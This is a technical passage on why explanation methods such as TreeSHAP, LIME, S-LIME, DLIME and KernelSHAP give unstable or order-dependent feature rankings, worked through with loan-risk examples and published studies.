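 order of columns in a credit table carries no information, but the order of words in a sentence or entries in a medical record does, so rearranging them gives the model a different input. *OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that predicts from a sequence of tests and medications whether a patient will stay in hospital for at least three days. For one patient, the model predicted a shorter stay but often predicted a longer one when the same entries were rearranged, so the change came from the model and not the explainer.

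Ordinary SHAP keeps the sequence fixed and so mixes the effect of an entry with the effect of its position. OrdShap computes a separate attribution $\gamma_{i,\ell}$ for entry $i$ at each position $\ell$, averaging over coalitions and over arrangements of the other entries. The importance of the entry's value is the average over all $d$ positions:

$$\bar{\gamma}_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{\ell=1}^{d}\gamma_{i,\ell}$$

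The importance of an entry's position is the slope of a straight line fitted to $\gamma_{i,\ell}$ against $\ell$. A positive slope means the entry raises the output more when it comes later.

Hill and colleagues illustrate this with items drawn from a pile. A hat is worth 3 if it comes after a bag and nothing otherwise. In the sequence hat, hat, hat, bag, right glove, right glove, the total is zero and so is every Shapley value. If the bag came first, the total would be 9, and the Shapley values would be 4.5 for the bag and 1.5 for each hat. OrdShap takes both arrangements into account, so it gives the hats and the bag some importance even in the original sequence. (The paper calls the hats' slope negative at one point, but by its own rules a hat is worth more when it comes later.)

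### Testing for a column effect

Controlled measurements of how often column order changes a ranking are hard to find. GitHub's *Issues* page for the shap package includes an April 2024 question about whether column order matters for SHAP values. Like Wagner's post, it shows that users run into the question, but not how common or large the effect is. An analyst can measure the effect for a particular model as follows.

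1. Freeze the model, the applicant, the background rows and the settings. Run the explainer on the original table with ten different seeds. The differences among these runs are the noise floor.
2. Reverse the order of the columns in the background dataset (for LIME, the training data), the applicant's row, the feature names and any list of categorical columns. Wrap the model in a function that restores the original order before each prediction, and check on several rows that the outputs match the original ones.
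3. Run the explainer on the reversed table with ten new seeds, and match the attributions to the features by name.
4. Compute a distance between rankings, such as the top-3 Jaccard distance, for every pair of runs. Compare the average over the 100 pairs with different column orders with the average over the 90 pairs with the same order.

Reversing the column order is better than a random shuffle for finding ties because it changes which feature comes first in every pair. The new seeds matter because runs that share a seed may share random draws.

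If column order acts only as a new seed, it doesn't matter which ten runs came from which table. The analyst can divide the 20 runs into two random groups of ten a few thousand times and recompute the difference between the averages each time. If fewer than 5 percent of these divisions give a difference as large as the observed one, column order probably has an effect beyond that of a new seed.

If the attributions are unchanged but two features have swapped ranks, the program is breaking a tie by position. If the attributions differ by more than the noise floor but the predictions match, the analyst should check the feature selection step first. If the predictions in step 2 do not match, the columns are reaching the model in the wrong order, and the analyst should fix that before comparing any rankings.

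## Can the same function get different SHAP rankings from two decision trees?

Two decision trees that give every applicant the same prediction can get opposite SHAP rankings, even without random sampling. This happens with path-dependent TreeSHAP, a fast method that averages over absent features using row counts stored in the tree. Those counts depend on the split order, which is the order in which a tree tests features from the root down. Two trees that compute the same function can therefore have different value functions.

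### Following the branches

Every node of a trained tree records how many training rows reached it. To value a coalition, the program starts at the root. If the feature tested there is known, it follows the branch that matches the applicant's value. If the feature is absent, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each by its share of the training rows. It repeats this at every node until it reaches the leaves:

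$$v(S;T)=\begin{cases} v(S;T_x) & \text{if } S \text{ contains the feature tested at the root of } T\\[4pt] \dfrac{n_L}{n}\,v(S;T_L)+\dfrac{n_R}{n}\,v(S;T_R) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$T_L$ and $T_R$ are the two subtrees below the root, $n_L$ and $n_R$ are their training counts, $n$ is the total, and $T_x$ is the subtree the applicant's value leads to. At a leaf, $v$ is the leaf's prediction. For an ensemble, the program adds the values from all the trees.

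The two scikit-learn trees mentioned earlier show the effect, since they gave attributions of 32.5 and 17.5 in opposite orders. Their training data had 1,000 rows and two yes-or-no features. We can call the features large loan and low savings, and think of the target as a risk score.

| Large loan | Low savings | Rows | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 400 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 100 | 50 |
| Yes | No | 100 | 50 |
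| Yes | Yes | 400 | 100 |

Suppose the applicant has a large loan and low savings, and the tree tests loan size first.

- With nothing known, the program averages over every branch and gets the mean score of all 1,000 rows, which is 50.
- With only loan size known, it follows the large-loan branch. Of the 500 rows there, 100 have a score of 50 and 400 have a score of 100, so the value is 90.
- With only savings known, it has to average over the two loan branches, which hold 500 rows each. Low savings leads to 50 in one and 100 in the other, so the value is 75.
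- With both known, it reaches the applicant's own leaf, which predicts 100.

| Adding order | Credit to loan size | Credit to savings |
|---|---|---|
| Loan size, then savings | 90 − 50 = 40 | 100 − 90 = 10 |
| Savings, then loan size | 100 − 75 = 25 | 75 − 50 = 25 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 32.5 | 17.5 |

If the tree tests savings first, the 90 and the 75 swap, and so do the attributions. Both trees still predict 0, 50, 50 and 100 for the four combinations. The data are symmetric in the two features, so either is an equally good first split, and only the training seed determined which one went at the root. The main reason given for rejecting the applicant therefore depends on a random draw that had no effect on any prediction.

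### Why the root feature is treated differently

In these data, 80 percent of people with large loans have low savings, and vice versa. When loan size is at the root, the counts below it describe only people with large loans, so the value of 90 takes the correlation into account and is the conditional expectation. When only savings is known, the program averages over loan size at the root before it reaches the savings test. It weights large and small loans equally, because they are evenly split in the whole training set, although most people with low savings have large loans. The resulting 75 is the interventional value.

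| Value function | Only loan size known | Only savings known | Attributions (loan size, savings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 75 | 75 | 25, 25 |
| Conditional | 90 | 90 | 25, 25 |
| Path-dependent, loan size at root | 90 | 75 | 32.5, 17.5 |
| Path-dependent, savings at root | 75 | 90 | 17.5, 32.5 |

Interventional and conditional SHAP each give a tie because they treat the two features alike. The path-dependent rule mixes the two approaches, and the split order determines which approach it applies to each feature. If each combination had 250 rows, the features would be independent and all four rows of the table would be the same. This is why the fever and cough tree gives each symptom 30 points whichever one it tests first.

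### The proof by example

An implementation-invariant method gives the same attributions to any two models that give the same output for every input. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) proves with a counterexample that path-dependent TreeSHAP is not implementation-invariant. The counterexample uses a function of two features, each between −1 and 1. The function equals 2.03 if feature 2 is negative. If feature 2 is positive, it equals 1 when feature 1 is negative and 2 when feature 1 is positive.

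One tree tests feature 2 first and needs three leaves. The other tests feature 1 first and needs four. In the training data, both features are negative in 33 percent of rows and both are positive in 39 percent. Only feature 1 is negative in 27 percent, and only feature 2 in the remaining 1 percent. For an input with a negative feature 1 and a positive feature 2, the prediction is 1 and the baseline is 1.74. The rule gives these attributions:

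| Method and tree | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, feature 2 at root | −0.490 | −0.250 | Feature 1 |
| Path-dependent, feature 1 at root | −0.287 | −0.453 | Feature 2 |
| Interventional, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 | Feature 1 |

The ranking reverses for every input in this region, which contains 27 percent of the data. (Filom and colleagues rank by signed value, so they name the opposite feature as the top one for each tree, but the order reverses either way.)

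After the first split, the remaining variance is 0.160 for one tree and 0.158 for the other, so training could plausibly produce either. Filom and colleagues chose these numbers to answer a possible objection, that training picks the better tree and so makes the other irrelevant.

The root feature got the larger attribution in the loan example, where a large loan made the applicant's low savings more likely. It gets the smaller one here because a positive feature 2 makes this input's negative feature 1 less likely. An analyst therefore can't correct the ranking simply by giving less weight to the root feature.

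### A change of sign

*Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the sign also changes. The function is 10 if two features are both low or both high, and −5 otherwise. Both are low in 20 percent of the data, both are high in 60 percent, and each mixed combination makes up 10 percent. The baseline is 7.

When both features are low, the prediction is 10. If the tree tests feature 1 first, the value is 5 when only feature 1 is known and −0.5 when only feature 2 is known, so feature 1 gets +4.25 and feature 2 gets −1.25. If the tree tests feature 2 first, feature 1 gets −1.25 and feature 2 gets +4.25, so feature 1 appears to have lowered the prediction instead of raising it. Interventional SHAP gives each feature +1.5 for both trees.

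More data would not help, because as the training set grows, the shares in the branches converge to their population values and feature 1's attribution in the first tree converges to 4.25 instead of 1.5. Liu and colleagues therefore call the method statistically inconsistent, because it does not converge to the interventional value. In the terms used here, the method has a different estimand, which depends on the tree's layout as well as the function and the data.

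Ensembles can reduce the effect because attributions add up across trees. A forest that averaged equal numbers of the two loan trees would give each feature 25 points, but real ensembles may not balance so evenly. Liu and colleagues trained XGBoost models, which are ensembles of boosted trees, on simulated data with two features whose correlation was 0.3. Over 100 simulations, adding background rows did not reduce path-dependent TreeSHAP's error relative to the interventional values, but it substantially reduced the error of their own algorithm, FastPD.

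They also compared the two approaches on 96 real datasets, after splitting each model into main effects and interactions. On 33 datasets, the path-dependent rule changed the average importance of leading components by more than 30 percent. On nine datasets, FastPD with 100 background rows differed that much from FastPD with all of them. These figures measure changes in the size of average importance, so they don't show how often an individual's feature ranking changes.

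### Why rerunning it reveals nothing

Path-dependent TreeSHAP uses no random numbers, so a thousand reruns on the first loan tree would all return 32.5 and 17.5, and the noise floor is zero. The tree should also pass the column-order test, because a frozen tree keeps its split order however the analyst arranges the columns. Retraining with other seeds might expose the problem, but it usually changes the function too.

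A more direct check is to explain the same prediction with interventional SHAP, using the training data as the background. If the top features differ, the ranking depends on how the method fills in absent features, and the analyst has to decide which quantity the applicant should receive. But this check can miss a problem. In the example by Filom and colleagues, the interventional ranking agrees with the path-dependent ranking for one tree and contradicts it for the other, so an analyst who had only the first tree would see no disagreement.

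SHAP's tree explainer also has a faster `approximate=True` option, which is even more sensitive to split order. According to SHAP's documentation, it uses a method by Saabas that considers only a single feature order. In the loan trees, the average score rises from 50 at the root to 90 and then to 100, so this option would give 40 points to whichever feature the tree tests first and 10 to the other. Break Down has the same weakness, but here the order is set by the tree's splits.

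### The case for using it anyway

Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (*Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, 2026) acknowledge that equivalent trees can get different explanations, but say that path-dependent SHAP is still the most widely used variant because it is efficient. The running time of path-dependent SHAP does not depend on the size of a background dataset. Liu and colleagues timed several methods on an XGBoost model with 20 trees, using the same 8,000 rows as the data to explain and as the background. Path-dependent TreeSHAP took about 0.09 seconds, and the standard interventional version took 295 seconds.

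The method also needs no background dataset, because the tree already contains the counts. An analyst who has the model but not the training data can still use it.

A more principled argument for the path-dependent rule is that the unrealistic composites in interventional SHAP make explanations unreliable and open to manipulation. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) cites earlier work that makes this argument, and uses the path-dependent rule as a convenient approximation of the conditional distribution. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) similarly describes path-dependent SHAP as roughly "true to the data" and interventional SHAP as "true to the model".

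The loan example shows the limits of this argument. A conditional expectation depends only on the function and the data, so a method fully true to the data would give both trees the same attributions. The path-dependent rule computes the correct conditional value for the feature at the root but ignores the correlation for the other feature. Filom and colleagues show that, in general, the rule's value function estimates neither the conditional nor the interventional one, even with very large datasets.

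Speed is also a weaker argument for path-dependent TreeSHAP than it was. In the same timing test, FastPD took 1.26 seconds to compute everything needed for interventional values with all 8,000 background rows, about 14 times as long as path-dependent TreeSHAP. A bank would hardly notice the difference for a single applicant.

For some trees, the stored counts are enough to compute interventional values. CatBoost, another library for boosted trees, builds trees that apply the same test at every node of a given level. Each possible combination of test results then has its own leaf and row count. Filom and colleagues use these counts to compute interventional SHAP for the whole training set without a separate background dataset. The loan trees have the same structure, so their leaf counts of 400, 100, 100 and 400 are enough to get the interventional values of 25 and 25.

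### Which version the package runs

By default, `TreeExplainer` in the shap package runs interventional SHAP if the analyst passes a background dataset and path-dependent TreeSHAP otherwise. According to the documentation, this setting, "auto", has been the default since version 0.47. The previous default was "interventional", so older papers and tutorials may describe the default differently.

Two analysts can therefore explain the same tree with the same release of the package and get different rankings because one wrote `TreeExplainer(model)` and the other wrote `TreeExplainer(model, data)`. To avoid this, they can set `feature_perturbation` explicitly and report it with the ranking. The units may also differ, because the default output for an XGBoost classifier is in log odds and the package can explain probabilities only when `feature_perturbation` is interventional.

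Passing a background dataset removes the dependence on split order, but the SHAP values then depend on which rows it contains. The documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random rows. Liu and colleagues report that the package uses no more than 100, so an analyst who passes the whole training set may get values based on only part of it.

### Numerical error in deep trees

Path-dependent TreeSHAP values are exactly defined for any given tree, but a program can still compute them inaccurately. Linear TreeShap (2022) is fast because it avoids listing coalitions. For a single leaf, the value function is a product with one factor for each feature on the path. Linear TreeShap multiplies these factors into a polynomial in which each coefficient combines all the coalitions of one size. These coefficients are enough to compute the Shapley values because the Shapley weights depend only on a coalition's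 size.

To save time, the algorithm stores each polynomial as its values at a set of points and later inverts a matrix to recover the result. Li and colleagues trace the error to this inversion. The matrix's condition number, which measures how much it can magnify small rounding errors, grows exponentially with the depth of the tree and is above 100,000 at depth 20.

They tested Linear TreeShap on trees of increasing depth, trained on advertising-click data with 11 features. With so few features, they could compute the exact Shapley values from all 2,048 coalitions for comparison. Linear TreeShap's error was up to $10^{15}$ times that of their own algorithm, TreeGrad-Shap, which takes a weighted average of values at several points and so needs no matrix inversion. This ratio doesn't show how large Linear TreeShap's error is relative to a typical attribution, or how often it changes a ranking.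 The problem should mainly affect trees much deeper than XGBoost's default limit of six levels.

This error and the effect of split order are both the same on every run, but better arithmetic can remove only this error. Wettenstein and colleagues also use a weighted average, and report that eight fixed points are enough to reach the limit of the computer's precision. Their code replaces the earlier TreeSHAP code in XGBoost, starting with the release after version 3.2.0. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) warns that neither this algorithm nor TreeGrad-Shap handles underflow, in which the products along a very deep path become too small for the computer to represent. The new XGBoost code also keeps the path-dependent rule, so it would still rank loan size first for one of the loan trees and savings first for the other.

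## Why does LIME rank features differently on each run?

LIME fits its surrogate model to artificial applicants, and each run draws new ones unless the analyst fixes the random seed. The surrogate's coefficients therefore vary from run to run, and features with similar coefficients can swap ranks. Drawing more artificial applicants reduces this variation. Changing settings such as the kernel width can also reverse a ranking, even with unlimited sampling.

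### From artificial applicants to a ranking

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out the default procedure for a table of continuous features.

1. Divide the range of each feature into bins.
2. Draw the artificial applicants. For each feature, the program picks a bin, all with equal chances, and then a value inside it. It draws each feature separately, so the correlations in the training data disappear.
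3. Run the model on every artificial applicant.
4. Note which features fall in the same bin as the real applicant's, and give each artificial applicant a weight that shrinks with the number of mismatches.
5. Select the features to show.
6. Fit the surrogate to the weighted data and rank the features by the absolute size of their coefficients.

The last step finds the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

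$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\Bigl(f(x_i)-\beta_0-\sum_{j}\beta_j z_{ij}\Bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_j\beta_j^2, \qquad \pi_i=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{m_i}{2\nu^2}\Bigr)$$

Here $x_i$ is an artificial applicant, and $z_{ij}$ is 1 if its value for feature $j$ falls in the same bin as the real applicant's and 0 otherwise. The weight $\pi_i$ depends on $m_i$, the number of features for which the two applicants fall in different bins, and on the kernel width $\nu$. The last term is a ridge penalty, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero.

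If the model always gives the same output for the same input, all the randomness comes from step 2. The analyst chooses everything else or accepts the package's defaults.

| Step | Setting | Default in the Python package |
|---|---|---|
| Binning | Bin boundaries | Quartiles |
| Drawing | Number of artificial applicants, $n$ | 5,000 |
| Weighting | Kernel width, $\nu$ | $0.75\sqrt{d}$ |
| Selecting | Number of features and method | 10, largest coefficients |
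| Fitting | Ridge penalty, $\lambda$ | 1 |

For the 16-feature credit table, the default width in LIME's documentation works out to 3, which matches the source code reproduced in Snyk's *How to use lime*. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default as $\sqrt{0.75d}$, or about 3.5, where $d$ is the number of features. Kopper, in *LIME and Neighborhood*, reports that the R version uses $\sqrt{d}$, or 4.

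Even at the narrowest of these widths, 3, an artificial applicant who differs from the real one in all 16 features still gets a weight of 0.41, compared with 1 for a perfect match. The default width grows with the number of columns, so this minimum weight is the same for every table. Ribeiro and colleagues expected LIME to be robust because distant samples get little weight, but with these defaults even the most distant samples get 41% of the weight of a perfect match.

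### What LIME converges to

Garreau and von Luxburg prove that as the number of artificial applicants grows, the coefficients approach fixed values. The proof assumes a bounded model, no ridge penalty and no feature selection. Rearranged, their formula for the limit is

$$\beta_j=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\pi f(x)\mid z_j=1]}{\mathbb{E}[\pi\mid z_j=1]}-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\pi f(x)\mid z_j=0]}{\mathbb{E}[\pi\mid z_j=0]}$$

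For savings, this limit is the weighted average output for artificial applicants in the real applicant's savings bin, minus the weighted average for the other artificial applicants. LIME estimates this difference, which depends on the bins and the kernel width as well as the model. Two applicants who fall in the same bin on every feature have the same limit, even if the model gives them different scores.

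The choice of bins can give a feature a coefficient of zero even when it affects the prediction. Suppose savings are spread evenly between €0 and €20,000, each extra €1,000 lowers the risk by one point, and the applicant has €9,000. With four bins, average savings are €7,500 in her bin and €10,833 across the other three, so savings gets a coefficient of +3.3 points. With five bins, the average is €10,000 both in her bin and across the other four, so the coefficient is zero. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this with a linear model of ten features, where changing from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero.

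The kernel width affects LIME's ranking when features interact. Suppose a model adds 30 points to the risk score if savings fall in the same quartile as the applicant's, and another 80 if loan size and credit history both fall in the same quartiles as hers. The other 13 features have no effect.

| Kernel width | Savings | Loan size | Credit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (default) | 30 | 20.8 | 20.8 |
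| 1 | 30 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 35.8 | 35.8 |

Loan size raises the score only for artificial applicants who also share the real applicant's credit history bin. At the default width, these applicants make up 26 percent of the total weight, so loan size gets 26 percent of the 80 points. At a width of 0.75, they make up 45 percent, and loan size overtakes savings. These numbers contain no sampling noise.

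Changing the kernel width can also change a coefficient's sign. When Garreau and von Luxburg explained a model trained on wine data at a range of widths, one of the first four coefficients switched between positive and negative. Kopper gives a simpler case, a random forest fitted to a wave-shaped curve. At one point on the curve, the surrogate's slope was −4.5 with a width of 0.08 but averaged +0.64 with a width of 2, because the wider kernel covered several rises and falls. But for a linear model, Kopper found that any width gave nearly the same coefficients unless it was too small.

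### How much the coefficients vary

Each run's coefficients differ from their limit by an error whose variance falls in proportion to $1/n$, as it does for an ordinary average. The coefficients vary because the surrogate is too simple to match the model, so its best fit depends on which artificial applicants are drawn. Unlike the data in most regressions, the outputs contain no noise, because the model computes them exactly. If the model were linear in the binned features, every run would return the same coefficients, apart from the small effect of the ridge penalty.

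In the example above, savings leads loan size by 1.6 points at a width of 1. With 5,000 artificial applicants and no penalty, the standard error of that gap is about 1.5 points, so loan size would rank above savings in about 13 percent of runs. With 20,000 applicants, this would happen in about 1 percent of runs. Loan size and credit history tie exactly in the limit, so their order is random at any sample size.

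Garreau and von Luxburg's theorem also gives a sufficient sample size, but it is far too conservative to be practical. For a model that outputs probabilities from 16 features, bringing the error below 0.1 with 95 percent probability would require about $8 \times 10^{21}$ artificial applicants. In their experiments on linear models with 10 and 20 features, the coefficients averaged over 100 runs of 5,000 samples each closely matched the theory.

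A narrow kernel makes the noise worse because a few artificial applicants get most of the weight. The effective sample size, $(\sum\pi_i)^2/\sum\pi_i^2$, is a standard measure of this. It is the number of equally weighted samples that would estimate an average about as precisely as the weighted ones.

| Kernel width | Approximate effective sample size | Shrinkage from the default ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
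| 3 (default) | 4,950 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 19% |
| 0.75 | 240 | 90% |

These figures are for 16 features in quartile bins and 5,000 artificial applicants. The penalty dominates the fit at narrow widths because its size is fixed while the total weight of the data falls. In *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) argue for dropping the penalty because it is usually used to handle noisy data, and LIME's data have no noise. Garreau and von Luxburg found that it makes virtually no difference at the default settings, and both conclusions are right for the widths considered.

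Garreau and von Luxburg also state that every coefficient goes to zero as the width does. This does not follow from their formula, which omits the ridge penalty, because they show that the coefficients of a linear model do not depend on the width. The penalty, which they kept in their experiments, would explain why the coefficients go to zero.

Kopper measured the noise by fitting 100 surrogates at each of several widths. The model was linear in two features, and the third had an effect only below a threshold. Below a width of 0.1, the coefficients were extremely volatile. Above about 0.7, they were stable but described the third feature's average effect over its whole range. The useful widths lay between these values, and this interval narrowed for more complex models.

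### Why the selected features jump

A small change in the samples changes a coefficient only slightly, but it can add a feature to the list or remove one. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) studies this with the lasso, an optional selection method in LIME. As the program relaxes the lasso's L1 penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, features enter the surrogate one at a time. The next to enter is the one most correlated with what the surrogate has not yet explained, so if two candidates are close, a small change in the samples can determine which enters first. As in forward selection, that choice then affects the later ones.

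Zhou and colleagues isolated the effect using a target equal to $x_1 + 0.75x_2 + 0.7x_3$, with independent features and no noise. Ordinary least squares would recover all three coefficients exactly from any reasonable sample. The lasso, given 1,000 samples, still picked the third feature before the second in about 20 percent of runs.

They then trained a forest of 500 trees on breast cancer data with 30 features and explained one prediction 100 times, selecting five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order changed. In a separate set of 20 runs, the same two features always filled the top two places, but only 61 percent of pairs of runs had the same feature in first place. That corresponds to one feature leading in 15 runs and the other in five.

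This experiment used 1,000 artificial applicants and the lasso, which are not LIME's defaults, so it does not show how often the defaults fail. The default of 5,000 artificial applicants would make the standard errors less than half as large, but forward selection, the default method for short feature lists, can produce the same kind of jump.

### S-LIME: sampling until the choice is clear

Zhou and colleagues' remedy, S-LIME, tests each selection before accepting it. Let $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ be the correlations of the two best candidates with the unexplained part of the output. S-LIME accepts the leader only if

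$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2 > Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat\sigma^2/n$ estimates the variance of the difference and $Z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5 percent error rate. The factor of 2 allows for noise in both the current run and a hypothetical repeat, because the aim is for a repeat to pick the same feature. If the test fails with a p-value of $p$, the program increases the sample to about $n(Z_\alpha/Z_p)^2$ and starts again. With 1,000 samples and a p-value of 0.20, it would ask for about 3,800.

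Zhou and colleagues ran both methods 20 times on each of 50 breast cancer cases and 50 hospital patients. For the patients, a neural network predicted sepsis from 25 measurements in each of 24 hours, which LIME treats as 600 features. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity of the top features (1 minus the Jaccard distance), so 1 means every run produced the same set.

| Features compared | Breast cancer, LIME | Breast cancer, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
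|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Top 2 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Top 3 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Top 4 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Top 5 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

S-LIME needs more model evaluations than LIME. LIME used 1,000 samples per run, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for breast cancer and 100,000 for sepsis. Without a limit, two equally important features would keep S-LIME sampling forever. When it reaches the limit, it makes one last selection without testing, so an analyst should check whether this happened. The test also covers only the order in which features enter the surrogate. LIME sorts the final list by coefficient, so features with nearly equal coefficients can still swap places.

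### DLIME: replacing the random draws

*DLIME* (Zafar and Khan, 2019) removes the random draws. It groups the training data by hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups. It then finds the training row nearest to the person whose prediction is being explained and fits the surrogate to that row's cluster.

The DLIME paper compared DLIME with LIME, at its default of 5,000 samples, on three medical datasets. Over ten runs on one randomly chosen patient per case, LIME's average Jaccard distance was between 0.09 and 0.18 for random forests and between 0.39 and 0.58 for neural networks. DLIME's was always zero because it is deterministic by design. LIME with a fixed seed would also score zero.

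DLIME has less data to fit than LIME, and the analyst needs access to the training set. Zafar and Khan divided each dataset into two clusters. The hepatitis dataset had 80 usable rows, 64 of them for training, so its smaller cluster had at most 32 rows for a surrogate with up to 20 features. Another sample of patients could give a different ranking, but rerunning DLIME would never reveal this. Using two clusters also defines "local" very broadly. Visani and colleagues warn in *OptiLIME* that the surrogate may fit the model badly where training data are sparse.

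### OptiLIME: choosing the kernel width

*BayLIME* (2020) and *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) both point out that there is no accepted rule for choosing the kernel width. *OptiLIME* treats the choice as a trade-off. In a one-feature example, widening the kernel made the coefficients more stable but lowered the surrogate's $R^2$, the share of the model's local variation that it captures. The analyst chooses an acceptable $R^2$, such as 0.9, and the program searches for the largest width that achieves it.

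Visani and colleagues tested this on a model that predicts the risk of death from 79 features. The search tried 40 widths for each of two people and took 123 and 147 seconds on a laptop. At LIME's default sample size, 40 runs require 200,000 model evaluations. *Green LIME* (2025) uses the same tuning method but calls it inefficient and unsuitable for models that take a lot of computation to run.

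One of the two people needed a narrower kernel to reach the target, and that explanation was less stable. Zhou and colleagues object that OptiLIME gains stability by widening the kernel, which changes the quantity being estimated, and does not improve stability at any given width. The search also starts from random widths and uses noisy scores, so two searches may settle on slightly different widths and add more variation.

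A high $R^2$ does not prove that an explanation is good. Kopper notes that a surrogate can fit almost perfectly if the kernel is so narrow that the "local" neighborhood covers little more than a single person. OptiLIME guards against this by preferring the largest acceptable kernel width, but the analyst still has to decide what is acceptable.

### Measuring the instability

An analyst who keeps ordinary LIME can measure how much its results vary between runs. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposes running it several times and comparing every pair of runs with two indices, each from 0 to 100.

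- The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common.
- The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) puts a 95 percent confidence interval around each coefficient. For each feature, it takes the share of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap, then averages these shares over the features.

They tried the indices on a credit model trained on loan applications from several Italian lenders. Ten runs for one applicant, with seven features each, took 10 to 12 seconds. With well-chosen settings, both indices were high, and the main reasons for the approval were a good credit bureau score and no missed payments in the past year. With a poor choice of kernel width and ridge penalty, each run gave a different explanation. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) later used both indices to compare versions of LIME.

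Neither the VSI nor the CSI measures the order of the features. If the top two features swap places in every other run, the VSI stays at 100. The CSI can also miss the swap, because noisier coefficients have wider confidence intervals. Two correctly calculated 95 percent intervals for the same coefficient overlap more than 99 percent of the time, however noisy the coefficient is. An analyst who wants to rely on the ranking should therefore also compare the ranks across runs.

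In the same paper, when the credit model used 100 features instead of 20, LIME gave almost all of them similar, small coefficients, which makes swaps likely. Visani and colleagues attribute this to the kernel, which gives near and distant samples almost the same weight when there are so many features. They also warn that a stable explanation may still describe the model poorly.

### Comparisons with a known answer

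In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Galera Alfaro and colleagues tested LIME on a model whose correct attributions they could read from the model itself. The model scores search results by adding up a separate function of each of 100 features. Their main measure combines, over all values of $k$, the overlap between LIME's top $k$ features and the correct top $k$.

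For documents that the model ranked second, the official version of LIME scored between 1.92 and 1.95, barely better than random rankings, which scored between 1.85 and 1.93. Increasing the sample from 500 to 5,000 raised LIME's score only from 1.92 to 1.94, so sampling noise was not the main problem.

A variant of DLIME did better, at 2.28 to 2.42. It clusters artificial samples instead of training rows, so, unlike the original, it is not deterministic. Gaussian sampling without clustering scored slightly higher, at 2.36 to 2.44. Both variants also drop LIME's bins and feature selection and convert the model's output to a yes-or-no label, so the gain probably comes from one or more of these changes rather than the clustering. On rank-biased overlap, which emphasises the top of the list, most methods scored about the same as random rankings, and none was best in every test.

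*Beyond Feature Importance* (2026), which compares methods for interpreting clusters, still lists sensitivity to sampling among LIME's weaknesses. The search results show that a larger sample can leave the ranking almost as far from the correct one as before.

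## Why does KernelSHAP give different answers for the same prediction?

KernelSHAP's attributions change from run to run because it evaluates only a random sample of coalitions and fills in absent features from background rows, which the analyst has often drawn at random too. The documentation for Alibi, another explanation library, gives the same two causes. Evaluating more coalitions brings the attributions closer to the exact Shapley values for a given background, but it can't correct for an unrepresentative background or determine which background the analyst should use.

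### The weighted regression

KernelSHAP treats the Shapley values as the coefficients of a regression in which each coalition is one data point and $v(S)$ is its outcome. It finds the attributions that minimise

$$\sum_{0<|S|<d}\pi(S)\Bigl(\phi_0+\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i-v(S)\Bigr)^2,\qquad \pi(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

while keeping $\phi_0$ equal to the baseline and the total equal to the model's output. The weight $\pi(S)$ is called the Shapley kernel. With these weights and every coalition included, the solution is exactly the Shapley values, even though an additive formula cannot match most of the individual outcomes.

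The kernel gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions, which show what happens when a feature is present almost alone or missing almost alone. In the 16-feature credit table, a coalition of one feature has 3,432 times the weight of a coalition of eight. But there are 12,870 coalitions of eight and only 16 of one, so the middle sizes still matter.

The three-way AND shows what happens when the sample leaves some coalitions out. Only the full coalition of loan size, savings and credit history has a value of 1. The six coalitions of one or two features all have a value of 0 and equal weights. A regression on all six gives each feature the correct 1/3.

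Suppose the sample misses two coalitions, credit history alone and its complement, loan size with savings. Loan size alone has the same value as the other two features together, so the regression gives it half of the total. Savings gets the other half by the same reasoning, so credit history gets nothing. A program wouldn't skip any coalitions with only three features, but with 16 it has to skip most of them.

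### Which coalitions the default budget covers

The shap package includes every coalition of certain sizes before it starts sampling at random. According to Olsen and Jullum, it includes all coalitions of a given size only if the expected number of random draws of that size, given the remaining budget, is at least the number of coalitions of that size.

For the credit table, the 272 smallest and largest coalitions pass this test and carry 49 percent of the total kernel weight. On average, about 441 of the remaining 1,808 evaluations would fall on coalitions of three or 13 features. There are 1,120 such coalitions, so the package switches to random draws, even though the remaining budget could have covered them all. At most 1,808 sampled coalitions then represent the other 65,262.

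The table applies this rule to SHAP's documented default budget of $2d + 2{,}048$. It leaves out the empty and full coalitions, whose values the program always uses.

| Features | Possible coalitions | Default budget | Included in full | Random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,022 | 2,068 | 1,022 | 0 |
| 11 | 2,046 | 2,070 | 2,046 | 0 |
| 12 | 4,094 | 2,072 | 596 | 1,476 |
| 16 | 65,534 | 2,080 | 272 | 1,808 |

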